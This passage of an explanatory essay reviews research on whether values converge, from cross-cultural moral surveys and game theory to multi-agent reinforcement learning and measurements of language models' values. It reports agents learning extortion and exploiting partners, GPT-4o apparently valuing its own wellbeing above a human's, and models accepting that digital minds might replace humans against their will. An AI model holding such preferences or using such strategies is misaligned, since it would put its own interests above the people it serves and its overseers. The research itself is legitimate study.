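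Six of those questions are about sex, marriage or death, which Curry and colleagues' seven values mostly leave out, so the two studies can both be right. Both studies cover obedience. Curry and colleagues found no society that condemned respect for superiors, yet countries have been moving apart on how much obedience matters in a child. These findings are compatible because societies can agree that obedience is good while increasingly disagreeing about how important it is.

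Someone who expects convergence could reply that all countries are on the same path and the West is further along it, so the gap would widen at first and close later. Forty years of data can't rule this out, but some details don't fit. Hong Kong and Canada grew richer by similar amounts between 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose in both, though faster in Canada. But Canadians came to think it less important to teach children to work hard, while people in Hong Kong came to think it more important. Two countries on the same path should not move in opposite directions unless the path reverses at some point.

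The survey answers also seem to reflect more than passing opinion. *Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce* (2025) found that people considered divorce easier to justify, and divorced more often, in nations that emphasise personal autonomy than in nations that emphasise belonging to a group.

### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies, and the statistician Francis Galton asked how many had arrived at their customs independently. Societies inherit norms from their ancestors and copy them from their neighbours, so, like related species, they are not fully independent cases. Anthropologists call this lack of independence Galton's problem.

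Curry and colleagues tried to reduce this overlap between societies by using a sample that anthropologists had designed for the purpose, with societies spread widely across the world. They found the seven values about equally often in every region, so it is unlikely that any of them spread recently from one place. But each region contained only about ten societies, so the comparison could easily have missed moderate differences. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not fully solve the problem, and no sample could remove the inheritance that all humans share. If people already praised loyalty to family before they spread out of Africa, all 60 societies may have inherited the value from one source. The 196 societies that Alfano and colleagues added make the overlap worse, because only the original 60 had been chosen to limit it.

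Moral and legal ideas have spread widely between large states in recent history, so Barrett and colleagues studied mainly small-scale societies, chosen from six continents. People in nearly all the societies studied excused a blow struck in self-defence or out of necessity, and this agreement is harder to attribute to recent copying. The two Western communities, where intentions mattered most, may count as little more than one independent case.

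Galton's problem weakens evidence of agreement much more than evidence of disagreement, because copying and inheritance generally make societies more alike. A difference between societies is more striking when they share ancestry or have long been in contact. The same researcher ran the ultimatum game with the Achuar and the Quichua, who both live in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Achuar offered 42% on average, and the Quichua offered 27%. Hadza in a large camp offered 40% on average, compared with 27% in small camps, although they share a language and a way of life. These samples are small, but they suggest that norms about sharing can change faster than we would expect from ancestry.

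The differences between societies are real, but it is much harder to say what caused them, because countries with a shared region or history are not independent cases. Scimex's *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* reports that countries in the same region have become more alike even as the world as a whole has diverged. The 76 national cultures in the survey therefore count as far fewer than 76 independent cases, and the growing distance between the West and everyone else may be one historical event that shows up in many countries. The Moral Machine results have the same problem. Awad and colleagues found that differences between countries correlated with modern institutions and deep cultural traits, but countries with a common colonial past or religion often share institutions and moral views for the same historical reason.

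### Disagreement about facts

A common reply to the evidence for variation is that people share more values than they seem to and disagree mainly about facts. For example, two parents may both want their child to live but disagree about whether medicine or a healer will save the child. If most moral disagreement were like this, better information would remove it, and we could learn little about values from the variation.

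The reply works well for some cases. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They expect catastrophe to follow even if the couple did not know they were related, they expect punishment to fall on innocent people, and they hold the whole community responsible for repairing the damage. They still understand that an unknowing couple is less to blame, and they reason about intentions when they judge other wrongs, though an outsider might conclude from their response to incest that they don't care about intentions. They treat blame and danger as separate questions. Anyone who believed that incest endangered the whole community might also want to repair the damage before considering blame.

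Factual disagreement explains less where researchers fixed the facts in advance. Barrett and colleagues told their listeners whether the poisoning was an accident, and the Moral Machine shows players who will die. Some room for factual disagreement remains, since a listener may doubt that anyone can know what another person intended. Refusals in the ultimatum game leave even less room, because although an offer depends partly on a guess about what the other player will accept, the player who answers knows exactly how much money is at stake. Hadza players refused 9 of the 21 offers that gave them a fifth of the money or less, and Machiguenga players refused 1 of 10. The numbers are small, and players may have brought different expectations from everyday life, but it is hard to name a fact about the game that would lead the two groups to agree.

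The answers to the World Values Survey are the hardest to classify. Someone may think abortion is unjustifiable because they believe a fetus has a soul, and many people object to homosexuality because they believe God forbids it. These look like factual beliefs, and a person who gave them up might change their moral view. But people also choose and reinterpret religious beliefs to suit what they already value, so a survey can't show whether the belief or the value came first.

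Some disagreements persist even when everyone has the same information. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, commenting on Curry and colleagues' study, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other, and the two then judged how to divide the earnings. The player who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought equal shares were fairer. Both players valued fairness and knew who had done what, but each preferred the division that paid them more.

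## What artificial agents learn by playing with one another

Computer programs can provide more independent cases than human societies can. An agent that starts with random settings and learns only by reinforcement has not been trained on human text and shares no ancestor with us. If such agents came to share food or punish cheats when researchers left them to play together, they could not have inherited the habit. Unlike biologists studying crows, researchers can also restart the same world as often as they like to see whether it ends the same way.

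Most of these experiments put agents in situations where each agent gains by being selfish, but all the agents do better if none of them is. The simplest such situation is the prisoner's dilemma.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what a player gets.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
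|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the partner does. Two players who see this both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition can change this. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. If both keep cooperating, each can expect a total of 3/(1 − δ), because the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

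3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. If δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting only 14. If δ is 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3.

Cooperation backed by permanent retaliation is therefore stable when δ is at least 0.5, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. But constant defection is stable at every value of δ, because a player whose partner always defects gets 1 in each round they defect and 0 in each round they cooperate.

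Unfair arrangements can be stable too. Suppose Ann defects every other round while Bob always cooperates, and each threatens to defect forever if the other departs from this pattern. Ann averages 4 points a round and Bob 1.5. Bob does best to accept this exploitation if δ is at least about 0.84, because rebelling would leave him with 1 point a round.

The folk theorem generalises these examples. If the players are likely enough to meet again, almost any pattern of play can be stable, provided it gives each of them more on average than the 1 point a round they could secure alone. Retaliation can even sustain a pointless custom, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the players punish. The theory of repeated games therefore doesn't predict a single morality. Someone who expects social minds to converge has to explain why they would reach one of these stable outcomes rather than another,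 and the way they learn might explain this.

### Apples, wolves and poisonous berries

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) replaced the two choices of the prisoner's dilemma with simple video games. In Gathering, two agents collected apples, which were worth one point each and grew back after a delay. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earned no points, but removing the rival left all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chased prey and earned a bonus if both were close by when one of them caught it. They hunted together more when the bonus was larger.

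Leibo and colleagues also compared agents with smaller and larger neural networks, the part of the program that training adjusts. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The likely reason is that the extra capacity helped them learn the harder skill in each game: hitting a moving rival rather than picking apples, and coordinating a hunt rather than hunting alone. This is some evidence against the idea that ability by itself leads to cooperation, although the networks were tiny.

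Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. The repeated prisoner's dilemma might lead us to expect the opposite, since cooperation becomes stable there only when the future matters enough. In Gathering, removing a rival brings more reward only later, so impatient agents had less reason to do it. The agents also treated each other as part of the environment and did not reason about how a partner was learning, which makes it hard for them to discover that aggression will provoke retaliation.

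In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tested whether a dislike of unequal rewards would help groups of five agents cooperate. In the Cleanup game, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, once agents have picked every apple in an area, none grow back there. Agents rewarded only for their own apples did badly in both games.

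The researchers then built inequity aversion into the reward, using a formula that economists had developed to describe people:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, rⱼ is another agent's, N is the number of agents, and each sum runs over all the others. α sets the penalty for having less than others, and β the penalty for having more. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose that, with these values, one agent has 9 apples and the other four have 5 each. Each of the four scores 5 − (5/4) × 4 = 0, while the richer agent scores 8.8. In the games, agents compared running totals that gave more weight to recent rewards.

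In Cleanup, it helped when agents disliked having more than others, and two of the five began clearing waste regularly. This kind of guilt worked only if most of the group felt it, because others could easily exploit an agent that did. In Harvest, it helped when even one agent in five disliked having less than others, because that agent fined the others for picking too much. The fines used up a large share of what the group could have gained.

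These results suggest why evolution might favour inequity aversion, but they don't show that it would. The programmers built the aversion into the agents, and Hughes and colleagues left open whether it could evolve. The two halves of the formula also solved different problems, so a species could easily have one without the other. That may be relevant to apes, since there is only limited evidence that they mind getting more than others.

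In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied rules about food. Their agents collected berries of 24 colours, worth four points each. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, every further berry was worth only one point. With no rule against the poisonous berry, agents never learned to avoid it, because the harm came so long after they ate it.

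In another version of the game, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent by changing the colour that others saw it as. An agent gained a net 15 points for punishing a marked agent and lost 20 for punishing an unmarked one. Agents first learned to punish, and then to avoid the berry that got them punished. In a third version, eating one of the harmless berries also marked an agent. Groups with both taboos avoided the poison better than groups with only the useful one, and earned more in total during the middle of training. The extra rule seems to have given them more practice at punishing and obeying. Some groups with only the useful taboo also relapsed into punishing agents that had done nothing wrong.

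The game treats all the harmless colours alike, so the agents would presumably have enforced a taboo against any of them. This resembles Darwin's distinction between the form of morality and its content: the agents learned to enforce rules, but their situation did not determine which harmless berry was forbidden. However, Köster and colleagues supplied the rules and rewarded agents for enforcing them, and they acknowledge that they did not show norms emerging.

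### Learning to cooperate by modelling a partner

Agents that ignore how their partners learn often end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even when cooperation would be stable. Several recent experiments have used agents that adapt to a partner or try to influence what that partner learns.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on games of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen habits, such as usually cooperating after the partner had cooperated. The agents had to work out from the play what kind of partner they faced, and they ended up cooperating with one another. When the researchers removed the simple programs, or told the agents whom they were playing, they ended up defecting.

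Weis and colleagues traced how this happened by training agents in stages. An agent that met many kinds of partner learned to adapt to each one within a game. The researchers then stopped this agent from learning any further between games and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means steering a partner into cooperating while taking the larger share. Finally, they paired two agents that had learned extortion. Each agent's attempts to extort the other made its partner more cooperative, and further training strengthened the effect.

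Neither agent cared about the other's payoff. They cooperated because each could put pressure on the other, and the partner that could no longer learn between games was exploited. If other minds came to cooperate for the same reason, they might cooperate only with those able to put pressure on them.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found something similar with language models. Agents trained to influence their partners' learning exploited every type of partner they met in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two other games. They had to cooperate longer with partners that began by defecting than with more cooperative partners before they could exploit them. The agents stopped cooperating once they could exploit their partners, as we would expect if cooperation had only instrumental value for them.

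Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used training to discover the rule by which an agent learns. The rule uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. In a tournament against established methods, it had the best average score, both overall and when playing against itself.

But when two agents with this rule played each other in training, the researchers credited both with the average of their payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, averaging removes the dilemma, because cooperating yields 3 rather than 2.5 if the partner cooperates, and 2.5 rather than 1 if the partner defects. These games made up 40% of the initial training. In the rest, agents received only their own payoffs, so averaging can't explain everything about the learned rule, but it directly rewarded agents for cooperating with their own kind.

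### What the designers decide

In all these experiments, the designers chose the reward. Training strengthens whatever raises the reward, so the reward acts as a final value fixed in advance. Agents can discover strategies, and perhaps norms, for getting apples, but they have no opportunity to decide that something matters more than apples. An agent might in effect come to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward, such as the green pixels that represent apples in Gathering. Nobody would have chosen this value, and the agent's score would not reveal it.

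The designers also chose the games. Part of Hughes and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma is that everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. When agents learn to cooperate in such a game, the result barely favors convergence, because people who think values depend on history would also expect competent learners to find a strategy that earns a high reward. Agents became aggressive when the game rewarded aggression, as Gathering did when apples were scarce.

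The experiments also depend more on human minds than the agents do. The inequity formula describes people, and the berry taboos are modelled on human food taboos. The three older experiments all came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Leibo was an author of each. We could learn a lot about one kind of world from a thousand training runs in it, but those runs might count as little more than one case as evidence about minds in general.

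A better experiment would let the rewards evolve. Each agent would inherit its rewards from a parent with small random changes, learn during its life how to obtain them, and reproduce if it found enough food. The researchers would decide what keeps an agent alive but not what it finds rewarding. They would simulate many worlds, including some where cooperation is useless or harmful, and run each one many times.

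If social life reliably leads to the same values, similar rewards should evolve in most worlds where agents live together. If values depend on circumstances, the rewards should differ between worlds but match between runs of the same world. If values depend on accidents of history, the rewards should differ even between runs of the same world. Researchers could then move the evolved agents to a world where helping has no advantage and test, before evolution can change them, whether they still find helping rewarding.

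### Worlds in which rewards evolve

*Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) mentions an early version of evolving rewards, by Ackley and Littman in 1991, in which agents inherited rewards that could mutate. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) applied the idea to the games Cleanup and Harvest. In one version, the five agents in a game learned separately but shared one evolved reward network, and this sharing proved critical. It resembles kinship, because an agent's companions carry copies of whatever makes it helpful. However, cooperation is beneficial in both games.

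Kanagawa and Doya (2025) came closest to running the better experiment in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*. They simulated a walled square in which prey ate food and predators ate prey. Animals gained energy by eating, lost it by moving, and were more likely to reproduce when they had plenty. Each animal inherited four numbers from its single parent, with random changes. These set how rewarding it found eating, moving, being near prey and being near predators, and each could be positive or negative. Animals inherited no behaviour, so each had to learn how to obtain its rewards.

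Kanagawa and Doya based their results on five runs of each world. In the standard world, each run lasted nearly 500 generations of prey.

| World | Rewards that evolved in prey |
|---|---|
| Standard | Being near predators was mostly unpleasant in three runs and mostly pleasant in two |
| Predators that catch prey more easily | Stronger fear of predators and stronger attraction to other prey |
| Less food | About the same fear, but more prey disliked being near one another |
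| More food | Most prey found being near predators pleasant |
| Pitfalls instead of predators | All five runs evolved attraction to the pitfalls and dislike of one another |

The standard world is the most informative for convergence. All five runs began with rewards close to zero and had the same physics, food and predators, yet some produced a positive reward for being near a predator and others a negative one. In the two runs where prey were attracted to predators, the prey were also strongly attracted to one another, so living in groups may have replaced escaping alone as a defence.

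Some of this difference might disappear with time. In one run, a sociable lineage and a fearful one lived side by side for millions of steps, and the fearful one eventually became more numerous. But the rewards may never settle. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that when agents evolve together, each one's behaviour changes what is useful to the others, so the best rewards keep shifting.

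Even a positive reward for eating did not always evolve. Predators that caught prey easily often evolved a negative one, perhaps because greedy predators risk running short of prey. In one run where predators found eating very rewarding, the number of prey fell suddenly and the predators died out. The attraction to pitfalls is more simply explained by the uneaten food that collected around them.

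The experiment is a limited test of convergence. The designers decided which four things could be rewarding, and another animal's welfare was not among them. An animal that likes being near others may only be hiding in the crowd. Kanagawa and Doya also left out runs in which a population died out (8 of the 13 runs in the world with more food), so the results describe only populations that survived. And these animals could not reflect on their values. Still, the results suggest that for very simple minds, living in the same world is not enough to produce the same values.

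*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes another way to reduce designers' control. An agent would earn a reward for each related set of genes still alive, in proportion to how closely it matched the agent's own, and would have to discover how to keep those genes alive. This leaves the agent's strategy more open than a reward for apples does. But the reward would already include concern for relatives, so finding that concern in the agents would not show that it had evolved.

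### Conventions and conformity among language models

Groups of language models can settle on norms that no designer chose. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of a model played a naming game in random pairs. Each copy picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy had a record of only its own last five games, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. Even so, the whole group came to use one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested.

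A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), used the choice probabilities of four models to simulate groups choosing between paired words. Given "her" and "his", groups based on two of the models settled on "her" and groups based on the other two settled on "his", although the four models individually had almost the same initial preference. In other cases, a group settled on the word its members had initially disfavoured. An observer who knew only the members' initial preferences and the rules of the game could not have predicted the norm.

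Groups of models also conform when they get no reward for agreeing. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) showed agents the current opinions of everyone else in a group and asked them to choose between two options, neither of which was better. Nearly all the models tended to follow the majority, though less strongly in larger groups. Agents based on simpler models could reach consensus in groups of about 30, and those based on the most capable models in groups of up to about 1,000, according to *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, AlphaGalileo's report on the version published in 2026.

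De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied what happens when models do have a preference. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

P = ½ (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1)

Here m is the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the agent's own leaning. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. With invented values of β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion about 60% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, m is −0.8 and the agent chooses the first only about 6% of the time. Such a group can keep an opinion for a long time even though every member leans against it.

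In experiments, groups of 50 agents based on one model considered whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex. Groups that began evenly divided always settled on self-identification, but when 90% of the agents began by favouring biological sex, virtually every group settled on that instead. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups based on the same model always returned to favouring renewables, because the model's leaning towards them was strong enough to overcome conformity.

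Groups of agents don't always agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked language-model agents to settle on a number when none had a preference about which one. The groups often ran out of time or stalled, and larger groups did worse.

Agreement of this kind comes from conformity rather than reflection. These agents also learned from human text, which describes conventions, conformity and many experiments on both. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to critics who argue that the naming-game results could come from such text. Their objection is weaker for a group's choice of letter, since no human society has a norm about that, than for the agents' habit of following others. If models learned that habit from people, they are not a second independent case of it.

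## Which values language models express, and how alike they are

Researchers can ask a language model what it values, which they can't do with a crow or a mouse. Models from rival companies often give similar answers. But training shaped those answers, and a model that describes itself as honest may still mislead people. Before treating the agreement as evidence about values, we need to know how closely the answers match and whether the models act on them.

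### Ways of measuring a model's values

Many researchers began by giving models questionnaires designed for people, such as opinion surveys, personality inventories and tests of political orientation. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) review this work and point out that results often changed when researchers translated or reordered the questions or asked for a different form of reply. Ratings are also hard to compare across models, because a 7 from one could mean the same as a 5 from another.

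In a forced choice, the researcher describes two outcomes and the model has to pick one, which avoids the rating scale. But a model with no preference still has to answer, so something irrelevant may determine its choice. Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* describes an experiment that gave models self-driving car dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine. Labelling the options with letters instead of numbers could change a model's choice.

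Both methods record a model's responses in a test. To see which values come up in ordinary use, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, analysed about 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025. It used Claude to pick out the roughly 308,000 that involved subjective judgement and to name the values expressed in Claude's replies, which came to 3,307. The most common, such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency, describe a good assistant. Others depended on the topic. Claude's replies emphasised healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when they asked about disputed events. The replies strongly supported the user's expressed values in 28% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%.

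These conversations are more realistic than tests, but users chose the topics, so the most common values partly reflect what people want from an assistant. The study also covered only one company's models, so it can't show how alike different models are, and it used Claude to judge Claude's own conversations.

Researchers can also give a model a task with no assigned goal and watch what it pursues. This measures conduct directly, but it is hard to separate preference from skill, since a model may avoid hard goals only because it is bad at reaching them.

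### How choices become a scale

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used forced choices to test 23 models' preferences among 500 written outcomes. These ranged from trivial, such as receiving a kayak, to catastrophic, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth. A few concerned AI itself, such as Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. The researchers showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some pairs, concentrating on those whose outcomes seemed close in value.

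They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce the choices. In the statistical model they used, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. The probability that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ converts a difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. In an invented example, saving a child has an average utility of 2, receiving a horse has 0.5, and both have a spread of 1. The difference is 1.5, which divided by √2 gives 1.06, so the model should choose saving the child over receiving the horse about 86% of the time. Fitting works backwards from the observed percentages to the utilities.

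No set of utilities can fit contradictory choices. If a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak, no three numbers can describe its preferences. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time, and that utilities fitted models' choices better as the models became more capable. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

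Even large models sometimes gave the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. When they had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, because treating such answers as a 50–50 split made the utilities fit better. This argument is not conclusive, because averaging over both orders would improve the fit even if the bias towards a letter did not express indifference.

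The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, relabelled the options or put the questions after a long passage of computer code. This may be consistent with the self-driving car experiment, where new labels could change a decision, because relabelling can change the answer to one close dilemma while barely changing a scale fitted to thousands of answers.

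### How alike the models are

To compare two models, Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities as a list and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σ uᵢ² × √Σ vᵢ²)

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the two models' utilities for outcome i. The result is 1 if the two lists of utilities are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The researchers ordered the models by their scores on a test of general knowledge. More capable models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different companies, and the spread between models of similar ability shrank as scores rose.

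For comparison, the researchers also had one model imitate American politicians. The correlation between its versions of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, and between its versions of Sanders and Donald Trump it was 0.13. On 150 proposals for US policy, most of the actual models clustered closely together on the left. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* repeated the forced-choice procedure on more recent models and again found generally similar preferences, such as for saving more lives rather than fewer and people rather than animals.

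A high cosine can hide a lot of disagreement, because extreme outcomes dominate the calculation. The utilities in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty falls by 10% | 3 | 3 |
| You receive a kayak | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| You receive a horse | 0 | 0 |
| You spend an hour writing an essay | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| An asteroid devastates the Earth | −3 | −3 |

These models rank the three middle outcomes in opposite orders. Their cosine similarity is still 0.95, because the measure almost entirely reflects their agreement about poverty and asteroids.

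The rise in similarity with ability could be due to random noise. Smaller models answer less consistently, which makes their lists of values look less alike. In a standard approximation, the measured correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two lists. Suppose the true correlation between two models' values is always 0.9. If both lists have a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlation is 0.45, and if both have 0.95, it is about 0.86. The models would seem to converge as they improved, although only their consistency had changed. This possibility weakens the claim that models' values move closer together as they become more capable, but not the finding that the largest models agree.

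Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text explains much of the agreement among models. They also found signs that models value some outcomes as means to others, such as working hard because it makes promotion more likely, so some of the shared utilities may be instrumental.

### How many lives for one life

In the most widely discussed results, Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may still answer no when asked directly whether it prefers people from one country over another.

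To get these figures, the researchers asked about different quantities of each good and fitted a curve in which the utility of N units is a × ln(N) + b. Two quantities are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If two goods have the same a, the number of units of good X that equals one unit of good Y is

exp((b_Y − b_X) / a)

The exponential makes the exchange rate very sensitive to the difference between the two values of b. If a is 0.5, one unit of Y is worth ten of X when the values differ by 1.15, and five when they differ by 0.8. So a shift of 0.35, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3, halves the number of American lives that the model would exchange for one Japanese life.

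Trhlik and colleagues tested whether such details stay the same when the task changes. They gave five models choices between 50 outcomes while the models were supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models reasoned in writing before they chose. A neutral version had no writing task. This experiment and a second one on countries produced over 1.2 million choices.

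| Comparison between writing contexts | Result |
|---|---|
| Ranking of all 50 outcomes | Average correlation of 0.96 |
| Outcomes whose rank changed significantly between at least two contexts | 61% |
| Exchange rate for the median pair of outcomes, highest context against lowest | 2.47 times as high |
| Money for a human life, highest context against lowest (median) | 1.89 times as high |

The broad order of outcomes held in every context. The ranking changed most among outcomes of the same kind, such as deaths averted in different parts of the world. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing for a video blog, and for none in the other contexts.

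The figure of 2.47 somewhat overstates the usual change, because it compares the two most different contexts out of five. Between a typical pair of contexts, the rate for the median pair of outcomes changed by a factor of about 1.55. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated the rates differently from Mazeika and colleagues. They set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's, which gives extreme results when the second utility is close to zero. This probably explains why a few of the rates changed more than a hundredfold, though it affects the median much less.

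Chance alone doesn't explain the effect of context. In the experiment on countries, models judged which of two countries had, for example, better vibes or a higher life expectancy. For one of the Llama models, changing the context significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons. Rewording the question altered them in 10%, and changing the randomness of the model's replies in 5%, which is about what chance would produce.

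A model writing a Reddit post may express the opinion it predicts a Reddit user would hold, and people also write differently for different readers. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers its user wants. The neutral version, a bare question with two options, has the same problem, because a model may give the answer it predicts an assistant taking a test would give.

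A preference has to hold across situations to count as a value. By that standard, the models share a preference for saving lives over receiving money, and for receiving money over owing it. GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives does not qualify until someone finds the same rate in other contexts. The evidence for agreement is therefore strongest where almost any view would predict it. Trhlik and colleagues measured how much each model varied, not how similar the models were to one another, so their results don't contradict the broad similarity that Mazeika and colleagues found. But they make it hard to tell whether two models agree on the details, because neither model has one fixed answer to compare.

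Some of the instability was common to all five models. On subjective questions, they all ranked poorer countries of the Global South higher than usual when writing for a video blog, and richer countries of the Global North higher in the neutral version.

### Agreement where people are undecided

Models also agree on some choices that people find nearly impossible. Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) describes how chatbots handle tragic trade-offs, in which every option gives up something important, such as workers' safety or the environment. It reports that all four models chose the same option in nearly 87% of trials and consistently favoured workers' safety, even though they rated the decisions as very difficult. People who are truly undecided choose roughly at random, and four people choosing at random between two options would all agree only 12.5% of the time.

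This agreement is much more revealing than a shared preference for life over money, because a reasonable person could have chosen either option. However, a single rule, to put human safety first, would produce nearly all of the 87%, so the figure doesn't represent many separate agreements.

Models also differ from people in how they allocate organs. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked several prominent models which of two patients should receive a kidney. The models differed starkly from people in how they weighed the patients' attributes, and they rarely expressed indecision, even when they could have asked for a coin toss. If models merely reproduced typical human judgements, we would expect them to hesitate where people do.

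*What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, November 2026) compared newer models on questions about the long-term future and found surprisingly similar answers to many of them. The answers were fairly accepting of digital minds replacing biological humans, in some cases against people's will, and of people handing decisions over to AIs if the gain in welfare was large enough. The models generally rejected bargains with rogue AIs and preferred a world with several powers to one that a single AI dominates. Their answers differed more on human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out, and on how to enforce a pause in AI development.

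If these answers are reliable, the models share a view that many people would strongly reject. But Gundlach calls the work exploratory. It took about two weeks, the evaluation was designed to cost less than $20 to run, and a language model helped to word the questions. Gundlach has not yet tested whether the answers change with the wording or situation, and the results on writing contexts suggest that some of them would.

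### Models that rewrite their own instructions

People might share values after reflection even if they don't share them now. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) comes closest to testing this in language models. Six models from four companies each began with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation). A model could draft instructions for itself, try them in test conversations, and then adopt them or declare that it had finished.

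Stroganov gave the models no goal in some runs, told them to make themselves happier in others, and in the rest told them to make themselves better in whatever sense they chose. Each of the six models did three runs under each condition, 54 in all. Stroganov then used a language model to break the prompts into separate statements and sorted the values they expressed into 21 groups. A value counted as universal only if it appeared in at least five of each model's nine runs.

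Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models from the first rewrite, and they remained even in a run with over 100 rewrites, although the wording kept changing. Other values differed between models, partly because Stroganov counted something as a value only if the prompt presented it as something to embrace. The Claude models wrote about safety as a rule to follow, so it did not count as one of their values.

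The models differed most in when they stopped. The two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run. GPT-4o did so in only one of nine runs, and when Stroganov extended one of its runs by hand, it was still adding material at the 101st version, such as frameworks for handling a crisis. Grok-4, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3 Pro fell in between. The choice of model generally mattered more than whether it was trying to be happier or better.

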